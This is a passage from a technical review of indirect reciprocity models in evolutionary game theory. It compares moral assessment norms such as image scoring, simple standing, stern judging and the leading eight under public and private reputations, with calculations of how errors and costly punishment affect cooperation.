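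Under image scoring, a donor has reason to care only about its own score. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated strategies that considered only the donor's own score, fewer than 0.1% of encounters ended in help. Agents did much better when they considered both scores. In one version, donors helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was still below a ceiling, and between 55% and 57% of encounters ended in help. The most common ceiling was 1 with perfect information and 4 with about ten onlookers per act, because an agent whose help mostly goes unseen has to help more often.

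The dilemma arises only when some people are labeled bad. Without mistakes or defectors, nobody is, so discriminators earn the same payoff as unconditional cooperators (ALLC), just as tit-for-tat players do. This is why Nowak and Sigmund attribute the decline of discriminators in their simulations to drift.

They worked out what happens when defectors arrive during this drift, in a two-round game where discriminators help everyone in the first round. With b = 5 and c = 1, defectors decline immediately if discriminators make up more than 40% of the population, and take over if they make up less than 25%. Between these values, defectors increase at first but then die out, leaving a larger share of discriminators than before. If 30% are discriminators and the rest ALLC when the first defectors appear, 60% are discriminators after the defectors have gone. Frequent invasions therefore protect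 cooperation, because defectors can take over only if drift has time between invasions to reduce the share of discriminators from above 40% to below 25%.

Discriminators gain from the invasion because the game ends before anyone can deny them help for their refusals. With a third round, discriminators who refused a defector in the second round can lose help in the third, and discriminators earn more than ALLC agents only while they make up less than half of the population.

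### What errors do to the labels

Mistakes create bad labels even when there are no defectors. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, opinions are public, and observers assign the wrong label to a share e of acts. Let h be the share of agents with a good label. With probability h a donor meets a good recipient, helps, and gets a good label unless the observer errs. With probability 1 − h it meets a bad recipient, refuses, and gets a good label only if the observer errs. The share of good agents stops changing when

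h = h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e.

Multiplying out gives 2eh = e, so h = 1/2 for any error rate e above zero. Half of all agents end up with a bad label, and agents help each other half the time, whether observers err once in ten acts or once in a million.

This happens because a discriminator's new label copies its recipient's old one. Errors are as likely to turn a good copy bad as a bad copy good, and no process restores good labels. Rarer errors only slow the change. Each time everyone has acted as donor once, the gap between h and one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. If all agents start with good labels and e is 0.01, a quarter of them have a bad label after about 34 acts each. With e = 0.001, it takes about 350. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with perfect information, agents acted as donors between one and five times on average, so errors at these rates would have had little visible effect.

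In a long-lived population, errors decide the outcome. At e = 0.01, discriminators earn an average payoff of 2 per round, counting one act as donor and one as recipient. A lone ALLC agent among them has a good label 99% of the time and earns an average of 3.95. These figures are nearly the same for an ALLC player among tit-for-tat players who make mistakes. Selection now strongly favors ALLC, which spread only by drift in the error-free model, and defectors can then invade.

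The figure of one half depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. In many models of indirect reciprocity, a donor who intends to help may fail to, but one who intends to refuse never helps by accident. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, make this assumption. If donors fail to help with probability ε and observers mislabel with probability e, the equation becomes

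h = e + h(1 − ε)(1 − 2e).

When donors accidentally fail to help 2% of the time and observers mislabel 2% of acts, only 34% of agents have a good label in the long run. More accurate observation lowers this share. With the same donor error rate, it falls below 5% if observers mislabel 0.1% of acts, and to zero if they make no mistakes. Accidental refusals keep producing bad labels, and under image scoring a population of discriminators can clear them only through an observer's mistake.

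### The criticism and the replies

Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) were the first to argue at length that selection does not favour image scoring. They used a different population structure that let them examine how much the earlier result depended on drift. Selection eliminated image scoring unless drift was very strong or the cost of helping was very low. Both conditions were present to some degree in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, which had a population of at most 100 and a cost of a tenth of the benefit. Leimar and Hammerstein also found that image scoring usually lost to a strategy of aiming for good standing, under which an agent can refuse to help a bad recipient without losing its reputation.

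Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that once agents make mistakes, indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring, whereas a standing strategy can be evolutionarily stable. Their result also applies to mixed populations. Nowak and Sigmund had found that cooperative mixtures of discriminators and ALLC agents can keep defectors out when there are no errors, but Panchanathan and Boyd found that defectors can invade these mixtures when errors occur.

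Michel-Mata and colleagues consider a benefit of five times the cost, with execution and assessment errors at 2%, and find that discriminators who judge by a single act persist only alongside some ALLC agents. The two types earn the same when discriminators make up about 21% of the population. Agents in this mixture help about 97% of the time, but a defector who joins them earns exactly the same payoff, so selection does not remove it.

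Those who defend first-order judgment, which considers only the donor's act, mostly accept this result but dispute its premise that observers have the extra information needed to judge refusals and have it right. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund had already described a standing strategy as more sophisticated than theirs but vulnerable to errors in perception. To excuse a refusal, an observer has to know the recipient's label, which depends on how the recipient treated a third agent and on that agent's label. *A tale of two defectors* concedes that image scorers need to attend only to what others do, while standing strategies require more. Michel-Mata and colleagues add that a refusal looks justified only to observers who agree with the donor about the recipient. This is a serious objection to standing when opinions are private, but it does not make image scoring stable, and it may be that neither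 norm is.

Soon after the criticism appeared, *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) reported an experiment on the separate question of which of the two strategies people use.

Other replies keep the simple norm and change the setting. Michel-Mata and colleagues let observers judge a person by more than one act, and find that discriminators who look at two acts and overlook one bad one can be stable.

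Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, rejects the assumption that donors and recipients are paired at random. In his model, a donor may give to anyone in its group or to nobody. Random pairing produced the familiar cycles of cooperation and defection, while partner choice produced almost maximal cooperation. A donor who can choose avoids a defector by helping someone else, so its record shows help, whereas a randomly paired donor's would show a refusal. This works only if a better recipient is available, and in many encounters, such as when one particular person asks for help, there is none.

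Kawakatsu and colleagues drop the assumption that agents meet only strangers. Their agents live in neighbourhoods and play some games with neighbours, whose latest conduct they see, and the rest with outsiders, whom they know only by public reputation. Image scoring sets these reputations from conduct in both kinds of game. Agents who play tit for tat with neighbours and discriminate among outsiders can resist both ALLC and ALLD, provided neighbourhoods are small and the two kinds of game are suitably balanced. An invader has to earn more than the residents of its own neighbourhood, and in a small neighbourhood its behaviour affects their payoffs as well as its own. An ALLC agent keeps helping neighbours whom a tit-for-tat player would refuse, which raises the payoffs of the agents it has to beat.

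This resistance is weaker than evolutionary stability, because the only invaders considered are agents who always help and agents who never help. It also disappears if every game is with an outsider. The model then reduces to ordinary indirect reciprocity with public reputations, and the scoring dilemma returns.

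## Standing and stern judging when everyone shares one reputation

Image scoring breaks down because a discriminator who refuses a bad agent becomes bad itself. Observers can prevent this by taking the recipient's label into account. Public assessment makes this easy, because donor and observer always agree about whether the recipient deserved help.

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) compares the four norms most common in the literature. Under all four, a donor is judged good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing to, so the norms differ only in how donors who face bad recipients are judged. The table shows the donor's label under each norm.

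| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The four norms keep defectors out equally well, because each gives a bad reputation to agents who refuse good recipients. If observers mislabel 2% of acts, a population of discriminators resists rare defectors under any of the norms once the benefit b exceeds 1.04 times the cost c. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators also do better than defectors in any mixture of the two that is more than about 21% discriminators. The norms differ in how they treat unconditional helpers and discriminators who refuse bad agents.

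Under shunning, a discriminator who refuses a bad recipient gets a bad label, as under image scoring, so assessment errors again leave half the population bad in the long run. Shunning is still evolutionarily stable. An ALLC agent also becomes bad when it helps a bad recipient, so it helps more often without earning a better label. When assessment errors are the only errors, discriminators earn 2 per round (one act as donor and one as recipient) and an ALLC agent earns 1.5. A population can therefore stay with shunning even though its members help each other only half the time.

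According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, researchers broadly agree that stern judging produces the most cooperation of the four norms, closely followed by simple standing, while shunning and image scoring generally cannot raise cooperation above 50%. This ranking assumes a single observer. The paper also finds that a public institution of suitable size and strictness can raise cooperation under any of the norms to the level of stern judging or higher.

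### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004, 2006) searched far beyond these four, testing all 4,096 third-order strategies. Only eight, now known as the leading eight, were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative. Simple standing and stern judging are among them, and all eight share these rules:

- A good agent helps a good one and stays good.
- Anyone who refuses a good agent becomes bad.
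- A good agent refuses a bad one and stays good.
- A bad agent helps a good one and becomes good again.

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) shows why a stable cooperative norm needs rules like standing and stern judging. When errors are rare, almost every donor is good. If good donors helped bad recipients, nobody would gain from having a good label. Observers must also penalise donors who refuse to help good recipients, because otherwise a donor could avoid the cost of helping and keep its good label.

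The last two rules together make bad labels die out. An agent is a donor as often as it is a recipient. A bad agent can redeem itself by helping when it is the donor, and good donors refuse to help it when it is the recipient. If that refusal made the donor bad, as it does under image scoring and shunning, one new bad label would appear on average for every one that disappeared.

The shared rules leave three verdicts open, all about dealings with bad agents. Each verdict can go two ways, which gives the eight norms. Two of them have no name in the literature, only a number.

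| Norm | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (L1) | good | good | bad |
| Consistent standing (L2) | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing (L3) | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging (L6) | bad | bad | good |
| Staying (L7) | good | bad | bad |
| Judging (L8) | bad | bad | bad |

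When two bad agents meet, the donor refuses to help under six of these norms. Under standing and consistent standing, the donor helps, because that is then the only way to regain a good label. Only simple standing and stern judging do not depend on the donor's own label, so observers have less to remember under these two norms.

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, pointed out that researchers still did not agree on how to assess people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. They proposed a norm called staying, under which observers leave the donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient's is bad.

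Murase and Hilbe found 16 norms besides the leading eight that are stable and fully cooperative when errors are rare. Under these 16, a bad agent regains good standing by refusing to help a good one. A bad agent therefore loses the benefit b but saves the cost c of helping once, for a net loss of b − c. This loss must exceed c, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Under the leading eight, the benefit need only exceed the cost. No other norm up to third order is both stable and fully cooperative when errors are rare, if its verdicts are fixed and each act changes only the donor's label.

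Letting an act change the recipient's label too can speed up recovery from mistakes. If observers relabel a bad agent as good as soon as somebody refuses to help it, an agent with an undeserved bad label misses help at most once. But this also halves the average loss from a bad label, because half of the time the agent's next turn is as a donor and it can redeem itself before anyone refuses it. Murase and Hilbe found that leading-eight norms with this addition are stable only if the benefit of help is more than twice its cost. They describe a general trade-off in which norms that correct errors faster need higher benefits to be stable.

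### What an unconditional helper loses

Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they label agents who help a bad recipient. Discriminators never do this, so they behave identically under both norms. The difference matters when an ALLC agent appears.

Suppose that b = 5, c = 1, and observers mislabel 2% of acts (e = 0.02) while donors make no mistakes. A discriminator always does what the norm approves of, so it has a good label 98% of the time. It helps 98% of recipients, receives help 98% of the time and earns 0.98 × (5 − 1) = 3.92 per round.

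Under simple standing, everything an ALLC agent does also counts as good, so the agent has a good label 98% of the time too. It helps every recipient, good or bad, and earns 0.98 × 5 − 1 = 3.90. This is 0.02 less than a discriminator earns, because the ALLC agent also bears the cost of helping the 2% of recipients whom discriminators would refuse.

Under stern judging, the ALLC agent keeps a good label after helping a good recipient unless the observer errs. After helping a bad recipient it gets one only if the observer errs. The chance that it is good at any time is therefore

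0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608.

It earns 5 × 0.9608 − 1 = 3.804, which is 0.116 less than the discriminators earn. Of that difference, 0.02 is the cost of the extra help, as before, and 0.096 is the benefit it loses when others withhold help. In general, the loss is ec under simple standing and e[c + (1 − 2e)b] under stern judging.

The table adds the other two norms and a lone defector, with the same error rate.

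| Norm | Discriminators labelled good | Discriminators earn | Lone ALLC agent earns | Lone ALLD agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 2.00 | 3.90 | 0.10 |
| Simple standing | 98% | 3.92 | 3.90 | 0.20 |
| Stern judging | 98% | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| Shunning | 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Both simple standing and stern judging are stable, but under simple standing ALLC loses only 0.02, which chance can easily outweigh. In a population of 100 agents who copy each other by the rule that Hilbe and colleagues use, with selection strength 1, a strategy that starts with one agent and earns the same as its neighbours takes over one time in 100. Under simple standing, ALLC would do so about one time in 300, so over a long period unconditional helpers will sometimes replace the discriminators. Defectors can spread once discriminators fall to about a fifth of the population. Under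 stern judging, a single ALLC agent would take over less than once in 800,000 attempts.

When everyone shares the same labels, judging indiscriminate helpers harshly protects cooperation. This does not harm discriminators, because they never help anyone whom the observer considers bad. When opinions are private, discriminators sometimes help people whom the observer considers bad, so stern judging loses this advantage.

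More accurate observation weakens the protection against ALLC, because fewer agents are labelled bad and an ALLC agent behaves differently from the residents only towards those agents. When one act in a thousand is mislabelled, an ALLC agent loses 0.001 per round under simple standing and 0.006 under stern judging. Accidental refusals would still create some bad labels even if observation were perfect.

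### How much error the norms tolerate

Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact stability conditions for public assessment at any error rate, whereas earlier results had mostly assumed that errors were vanishingly rare. A norm is stable if the action it prescribes is strictly the best one for the donor in every combination of the two agents' labels. For discriminators under a second-order norm, a good label is worth b, and the requirement reduces to two inequalities:

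- b × (chance of a good label after helping a good agent − chance after refusing one) > c
- b × (chance of a good label after helping a bad agent − chance after refusing one) < c

In the example, the left-hand side of the first condition is 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 under all four norms, well above the cost of 1. The left-hand side of the second is also 4.8 under image scoring, so a donor does better to help a bad recipient and the norm fails. It is zero under simple standing and shunning, and −4.8 under stern judging.

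Donors may also fail to help when they intend to, with probability ε, and observers may mistake a refusal for help, with probability m. Simple standing and stern judging are then stable if and only if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2e)(1 − ε)(1 − m)].

Assessment errors shrink the difference between the labels donors earn by helping and by refusing. Execution errors make a good label less valuable, since donors sometimes fail to help recipients who have one. Mistaking refusals for help lets some offenders escape a bad label. If all three error rates are 10%, the benefit of help must exceed 1.54 times its cost. A benefit of five times the cost leaves much more room for error.

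The two norms share exactly the same bound, so it cannot explain why stern judging does better in many simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the size of the payoff gap explains it. They compared each norm with all 15 other ways of acting, setting every error rate at 10%, and found that deviating reduced a player's payoff more under stern judging, at both low and high costs of helping.

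Staying has the widest range of stability among the leading eight. Under staying, a bad agent who meets another bad agent remains bad, so a good label is worth slightly more than under stern judging. With a 10% assessment error rate and no other errors, staying needs a benefit of 1.14 times the cost to be stable, while stern judging needs 1.25. The difference shrinks quickly as errors become rarer.

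The same conditions show how far observers can forgive refusals without considering the recipient at all. Under generous scoring, they always approve of help and approve of a refusal with probability

1 − c/[(1 − 2e)b],

which is about 0.79 in the example. Discriminators then have a good label 97.5% of the time and earn 3.9, and so does an ALLC agent or a defector who joins them. This is the counterpart of generous tit for tat at its limit. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms equalizers. They can sustain a high level of cooperation, but they are not evolutionarily stable, because defectors can spread by chance.

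### Contests between norms

In these calculations, rare deviants act differently, but the whole population judges by the same norm. To find out which norm would prevail, researchers have let groups with different norms compete.

Pacheco and colleagues simulated contests between tribes that could evolve any of the 256 third-order norms. They ran 500 simulations for each value of the benefit and recorded the last 1,000 of 10,000 generations in each. Stern judging emerged in every version of the contest, including imitation of richer tribes and a war of attrition in which richer tribes tended to hold out longer. Stern judging ignores the donor's previous label, although tribes could have evolved norms that considered it.

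They reached this result by recording, for each of a norm's eight verdicts, the value the tribes settled on in more than half of the runs. The resulting norm therefore combines the most common verdicts, and individual runs may have ended with different norms. In a separate test, they imposed one norm at a time and let the 16 strategies compete. Stern judging performed better than standing and simple standing over a wide range of benefits, and image scoring did considerably worse than all three.

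Kessinger and colleagues replaced conflict between tribes with choices by individuals. Their population has two groups, each with its own norm and its own shared set of labels for everyone. Agents play with members of both groups and tend to join the group whose members earn more. All agents are discriminators, so the competition is only between norms.

If both groups use the same norm, the larger one usually grows until it has absorbed the other, because its members agree with more of the people they meet. A norm is stronger than another if its group can win from a starting share below one half. When two groups are the same size, group 1 has the advantage if

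(b − c)(g11 − g22) + (b + c)(g12 − g21) > 0,

where g12 is the share of group 1 whom group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first part measures how well each group cooperates internally. The second measures which group receives more help from the other than it returns.

Kessinger and colleagues calculated these shares for execution and assessment errors of 2%. When stern judging meets simple standing, each group approves of about 96% of its own members. The standing group approves of 83% of the stern judges, who approve of only 75% of the standing group. With b = 5 and c = 1, the stern judges earn roughly 0.24 more per round because of this difference in approval, not because they cooperate better within their own group.

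Stern judging and simple standing can each beat image scoring from any starting share. Each can also beat shunning from as little as a fifth of the population when the benefit of cooperation is ten times its cost. Stern judging also beats the other leading-eight norms, though the norm called "judging" is stronger when the benefit is low.

The only other exception is shunning when the benefit is only twice the cost. Shunners approve of 7% of stern judges, while stern judges approve of 36% of shunners, so stern judges help shunners more often than shunners help them. At this low benefit, the loss offsets the stern judges' much better cooperation among themselves. But as a shunning group grows, it passes through a stage in which defectors could invade, so its success might not last. Stern judging does even better if agents interact mostly within their own group.

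These contests favour stern judging only because members of a group assign people the same reputations. When Kessinger and colleagues gave each agent private opinions, stern judging performed poorly and simple standing beat the other three norms across a range of benefits. Disagreement is harmful even between groups that follow the same norm. For example, when two equal-sized groups both use stern judging, each approves of 97% of its own members but only 47% of the other group.

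All this evidence comes from the donation game. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested whether these results hold in other games in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate. They examined 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging. Observers could consider both agents' labels and both actions, and reputations were again public.

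All of the leading eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game, but some are not stable in stag hunts, where the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. In a stag hunt, a bad agent trying to redeem itself cooperates, so a good partner earns more by cooperating than by refusing. Only a bad label would deter the partner from cooperating. ALLC agents therefore invade populations that follow standing, simple standing, L4 or staying, under which a good agent keeps its good label after helping a bad one, but they do not invade populations that follow stern judging.

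Stern judging requires two bad agents who meet to refuse each other. This fails in some snowdrift games, where the best reply to a refusal is to cooperate, because an agent who cooperates instead earns more even though observers label it bad for another round. Consistent standing avoids this problem by letting a bad agent redeem itself by cooperating with anyone. As under stern judging, a good agent who helps a bad one becomes bad. Consistent standing is the only one of the leading eight that is stable in every game Peña and colleagues considered, in the limit of rare assessment errors and no execution errors. They conclude that successful norms label as good exactly those who act as the population does. Simple standing breaks this rule because it labels agents good for giving help that its followers do not give.

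### Costly punishment

Stern judging responds to a bad agent only by withholding help. A harsher norm could require donors to punish, giving up α of their own payoff to reduce the bad agent's by β. When errors are rare, Glynatsi and colleagues find that such a norm can be stable if b + β exceeds both c and α. Withholding help is already enough whenever b > c, so the threat of punishment is unnecessary unless something weakens the incentive to help.

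Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak concluded in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009) that inaccurate information weakens indirect reciprocity, but that punishment may then do more harm than good. Kim and Murase explain in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) that agents punish more often when reputations are inaccurate, and that average payoffs often fall below the zero that a population of defectors would earn.

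For example, suppose b = 2, c = 1, β = 3 and α = 0.5, and observers mislabel 30% of acts. Helping a good agent then raises the donor's chance of a good label by only 0.4. Without punishment, a good label is worth 2, so helping brings in 0.8 but costs 1, and cooperation collapses. With punishment, a good label is worth 5, so helping brings in 2 and the norm is stable. But 30% of agents are bad at any time, most of them through no fault of their own. On average, an agent gains 0.7 per round from mutual help and loses 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 by punishing and being punished. Its average payoff is −0.35, so it would be better off if nobody helped or punished anyone.

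Now suppose observers label accurately but mistake 60% of refusals for help. The incentive to help a good agent is still 0.8 without punishment and 2 with it. But agents who follow the norm never refuse a good recipient, so hardly anyone has a bad label and donors rarely have to punish. The threat of punishment keeps everyone cooperating, and each agent earns about 1 per round. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) reports that norms with punishment are the most efficient stable norms over a broad range of conditions when refusals are hard to detect.

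Kim and Murase compared five kinds of inaccuracy under public assessment. The table shows how far the benefit must exceed the cost when each kind occurs alone and donors respond to bad agents only by refusing to help them. In the first two rows, q is the chance that information is available.

| Inaccuracy | What goes wrong | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost | Does punishment help? |
|---|---|---|---|
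| Incomplete observation | Nobody sees some acts, and the donor's label stays as it was | 1 | Not needed |
| Reputation fading | Donor and observers sometimes do not know the recipient's label | 1/q | Yes |
| Assessment error | Observers give the wrong label | 1/(1 − 2e) | No |
| Execution error | Donors fail to help when they mean to | 1/(1 − ε) | No |
| Perception error | Observers mistake a refusal for help | 1/(1 − m) | Yes |

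In the first row, observing fewer acts does not weaken the incentive to cooperate, provided that agents live long enough and share the same opinions. If others see only one act in four, a refusal is only a quarter as likely to damage the donor's reputation, but a bad label lasts four times as long, because the agent needs an observed act to clear it. With b = 5, a bad label reduces the agent's payoff by 20 instead of 5, so the expected loss from a refusal is still 5. If agents' lives are short, one who becomes bad may have no chance to recover and hence no reason to cooperate. If opinions are private, missed observations also create disagreement.

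Reputation fading corresponds to q in Nowak's formula and has the same threshold. Unlike an old label that nobody has updated, a missing label cannot affect how a donor treats the recipient. If donors punish known bad agents with β = 3, and punishing costs them no more than helping, the threshold for b = 5 and c = 1 falls from 20% to 12.5%. This works without reducing cooperation only if donors help anyone whose label they do not know. Kim and Murase compare this rule to the legal presumption of innocence.

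In all five cases, punishment is more valuable when agents rarely carry it out. Assessment and execution errors give bad labels to people who were trying to cooperate, who are then punished. Fading and perception errors mainly let offenders escape, so a stronger penalty deters defection without harming many cooperators. People in experiments are similarly selective. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, participants who can also build reputations punish much less, and mostly punish free-riders.

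## Private opinions: how disagreement undermines strict norms

Under public assessment, a stern judge can safely refuse a bad recipient because every observer agrees that the recipient was bad. When observers form their own opinions, the donor can no longer count on that agreement. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, a disagreement that starts with a missed or misread act can grow, because people who disagree about an agent also view that agent's later interactions differently.

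### One mislabelled act among three people

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki use a group of three to show how this happens. The three, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, start with good opinions of one another. Ben helps Ann, but Cal makes an assessment error and labels Ben bad. Cal later refuses to help Ben, as a discriminator should. Ann and Ben still think Ben is good, so they consider the refusal unjustified and label Cal bad. The table shows what each of them now thinks if Cal follows simple standing or stern judging, and so approves of his own refusal.

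| Observer | Opinion of Ann | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | good | good | bad |
| Ben | good | good | bad |
| Cal | good | bad | good |

An image matrix records people's opinions of one another, with one row for each observer and one column for each person observed. When someone acts as donor, everyone who saw the act updates their entry in that donor's column. Under public assessment, all entries in a column are the same. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) defines an agent's goodness as the share of people who consider that agent good.

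What happens next depends on the norm. Suppose Ann helps Ben. Under simple standing, help is good whoever receives it, so even Cal approves of Ann, and the next time he helps her everyone will approve of him again. Under stern judging, Cal condemns Ann for helping a bad person. Ann and Ben would forgive Cal if he helped either of them, but he now considers both of them bad and refuses, so one mistake has split the group into two camps.

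### Why stern judging ends at one half

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, calculated the long-run outcome of this process in a large population of stern judges. In their model, a fixed share of the population sees each act, observers misjudge independently of one another, and donors sometimes fail to help when they intend to. Each agent ends up considering a random other agent good with probability 1/2, whatever the size of the errors.

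The only exception is when everybody sees every act and nobody misjudges one. Observers then always agree, and accidental refusals do little damage. If donors fail to help 2% of the time, 98% of agents have a good label. But if observers miss even a few acts, that share drops to one half, even though they correctly judge every act they see. Accidental refusals create the first bad labels, and observers who missed different acts then disagree about those labels.

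Uchida and Sasaki explain that stern judging has no way of repairing a disagreement. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient. If the donor helps, one of them sees help for a good person and the other sees help for a bad one. If the donor refuses, their verdicts are reversed. Either way they now disagree about the donor too, unless one of them makes a mistake. Let d be the share of cases in which two observers disagree about somebody, and let u = 2e(1 − e) be the chance that exactly one of them errs. If everyone sees every act, disagreement stops changing when

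d = d(1 − u) + (1 − d)u,

which gives d = 1/2 for any error rate e above zero. The same equation gave one half for image scoring under public assessment, where bad labels rather than disagreements passed from recipient to donor.

A stern judge approves of a donor when the two agree about the recipient, so it also approves only half the time, whether the donor is a stern judge or a defector. With b = 5 and c = 1, stern judges earn 2 per round, while a defector receives help half the time, never gives it, and earns 2.5. Raising the benefit does not close the gap, because the defector gains just as much from it.

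Under private assessment, the share of good labels among stern judges is discontinuous at an error rate of zero. It is 50% whether the error rate is one in ten or one in a million, and 100% only if there are no errors. Under public assessment, the share is 1 − e, where e is the error rate, so it approaches 100% as errors become rarer.

### How long the collapse takes

These figures describe the long run, which can take a long time to reach when errors are rare. Uchida and Sasaki solved for the final state and illustrated the path towards it with one simulated run of 100 agents, who started with good opinions of one another. Observers missed 1% of acts and misjudged 1% of the acts they saw. After 50 acts, the agents still mostly agreed. After 5,000 acts, or 50 per agent, the image matrix was disordered.

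The equation for d shows that halving the error rate doubles the time helping takes to decay. Each time everyone has acted as donor once, the gap between d and one half shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e)². Starting from full agreement, with 1% assessment errors and no others, the rate of helping falls to 75% after about 17 acts per agent. With 0.1% errors it takes about 173 acts, and with one error in a million about 173,000. Helping decays about twice as fast under stern judging with private opinions as it did under image scoring with public assessment, because a mistake by either of two observers makes them disagree.

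Stern judges can also keep defectors at a disadvantage for most of the decline. With b = 5 and c = 1, a defector earns less per round than the stern judges until their approval of one another drops to about 56%. That takes about 54 acts per agent at a 1% error rate and about 550 at 0.1%.

The discontinuity therefore applies to populations whose opinions have had unlimited time to drift apart. If everyone starts with a clean record and acts as donor only ten times, stern judges who err once in a thousand judgments still help about 98% of the time by the end. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki acknowledge that their stability results assume games last long enough for initial opinions to stop mattering. Whether rare errors are harmless under stern judging depends on how many acts pass before something resets or reconciles opinions.

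### Sixteen norms under private assessment

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested which second-order norms are stable in the long run. Under such a norm, an observer labels the donor good or bad in each of four situations (help or refusal, towards a good or a bad recipient), which gives 16 possible norms. In their model, agents differ only in their norm. They all see every act, judge it independently, and help those they consider good. For each norm, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated whether a small minority following any of the other 15 could earn more than the majority.

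Only three norms can be stable: simple standing, shunning, and a norm that always labels everyone bad. The always-bad norm is stable at every error rate and every benefit-to-cost ratio, because its followers help only when they mislabel somebody as good. Stern judging is never stable. It behaves identically to three other norms under which the recipient's label always changes how the donor is judged, whatever the donor did.

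The table shows how often followers of the four familiar norms help one another in the long run, when the only errors are assessment errors.

| Norm | Public, 10% errors | Private, 10% errors | Public, 1% errors | Private, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 90% | 82% | 99% | 98% |
| Stern judging | 90% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 11% | 50% | 1% |

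Simple standing loses little cooperation when opinions are private. When errors are rare, a share e of its followers have just refused a good person they mislabelled as bad, and nearly everyone disapproves. Another share e have just refused one of these offenders, and nearly everyone approves. The rest have just helped somebody, which all observers count as good unless they make an error. Disagreement about a recipient therefore affects how observers judge a donor only when the donor refuses, which is rare.

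With 10% assessment errors, simple standing is stable when the benefit of help is between 1.92 and 4.38 times its cost. Its followers give and receive help about 82% of the time. Below this range, image scorers invade. They consider people bad even for justified refusals, so they help only 75% of the time, but they still receive help 78% of the time. When the benefit is this low, they save more by helping less often than they lose by receiving help less often.

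Above the upper limit, the invaders are agents who approve of everyone. They help 90% of the time, refusing only people they mislabel, and receive help 83.5% of the time. They give help 8.5 percentage points more often than residents do and receive it 1.9 points more often, so they do better only if the benefit of help exceeds 4.38 times its cost.

The stable range widens as errors become rarer. At 1% errors, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas put its upper limit at a benefit of about 26 times the cost. A benefit of five times the cost is outside the range at 10% errors but inside it when the error rate is below about 7%.

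### The leading eight and the conflict with simulations

Hilbe and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They simulated leading-eight strategies competing with ALLC and ALLD under private opinions, where observers missed some acts and misread others. Most of the eight, including simple standing, were no longer stable once observers misread acts. Even when one of them evolved, cooperation could drop considerably if errors were common. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to the criterion each study used. They ask whether a rare minority can earn more than the residents, whereas the simulations follow chance takeovers in a finite population.

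The choice of rivals may matter more. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, tested all eight norms against ALLC and ALLD, the same two rivals used in the simulations. They found that when assessment errors are vanishingly rare and there are no execution errors, simple standing and the three norms most like it resist ALLC only if the benefit is less than twice the cost.

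An ALLC agent has an advantage over an agent who approves of everyone, because it helps people regardless of its opinions of them. The agent who approves of everyone still mislabels a few people, refuses to help them, and loses its good standing with others. A follower of simple standing loses approval both when observers misjudge it and when it acts on its own misjudgments, so its goodness is about 1 − 2e, compared with 1 − e for an ALLC agent. The ALLC agent therefore gains eb more from being helped, loses about 2ec more by helping, and does better overall if b > 2c.

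When opinions are private, with b = 5, c = 1 and 1% errors, followers of simple standing earn 3.92 per round, an agent who approves of everyone earns 3.91, and an ALLC agent earns 3.95. Under public assessment, ALLC earned slightly less than the discriminators, because nobody condemned a discriminator for a refusal that it believed was justified. The main simulations of Hilbe and colleagues use the same b and c, so ALLC had a selective advantage over these norms, which could have failed without chance.

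The leading eight fall into three groups according to two of their verdicts. The table gives the long-run rates of helping when assessment errors are rare and donors do the opposite of what they intend 3% of the time.

| A good agent helps a bad one | A bad agent helps a bad one | Norms | Rate of helping | Vulnerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good or bad | Standing, simple standing, L4, staying | up to 97% | ALLC at high benefits |
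| bad | good | Consistent standing, L5 | about 80% | ALLC, but less than the norms above |
| bad | bad | Stern judging, judging | 50% or less | ALLD |

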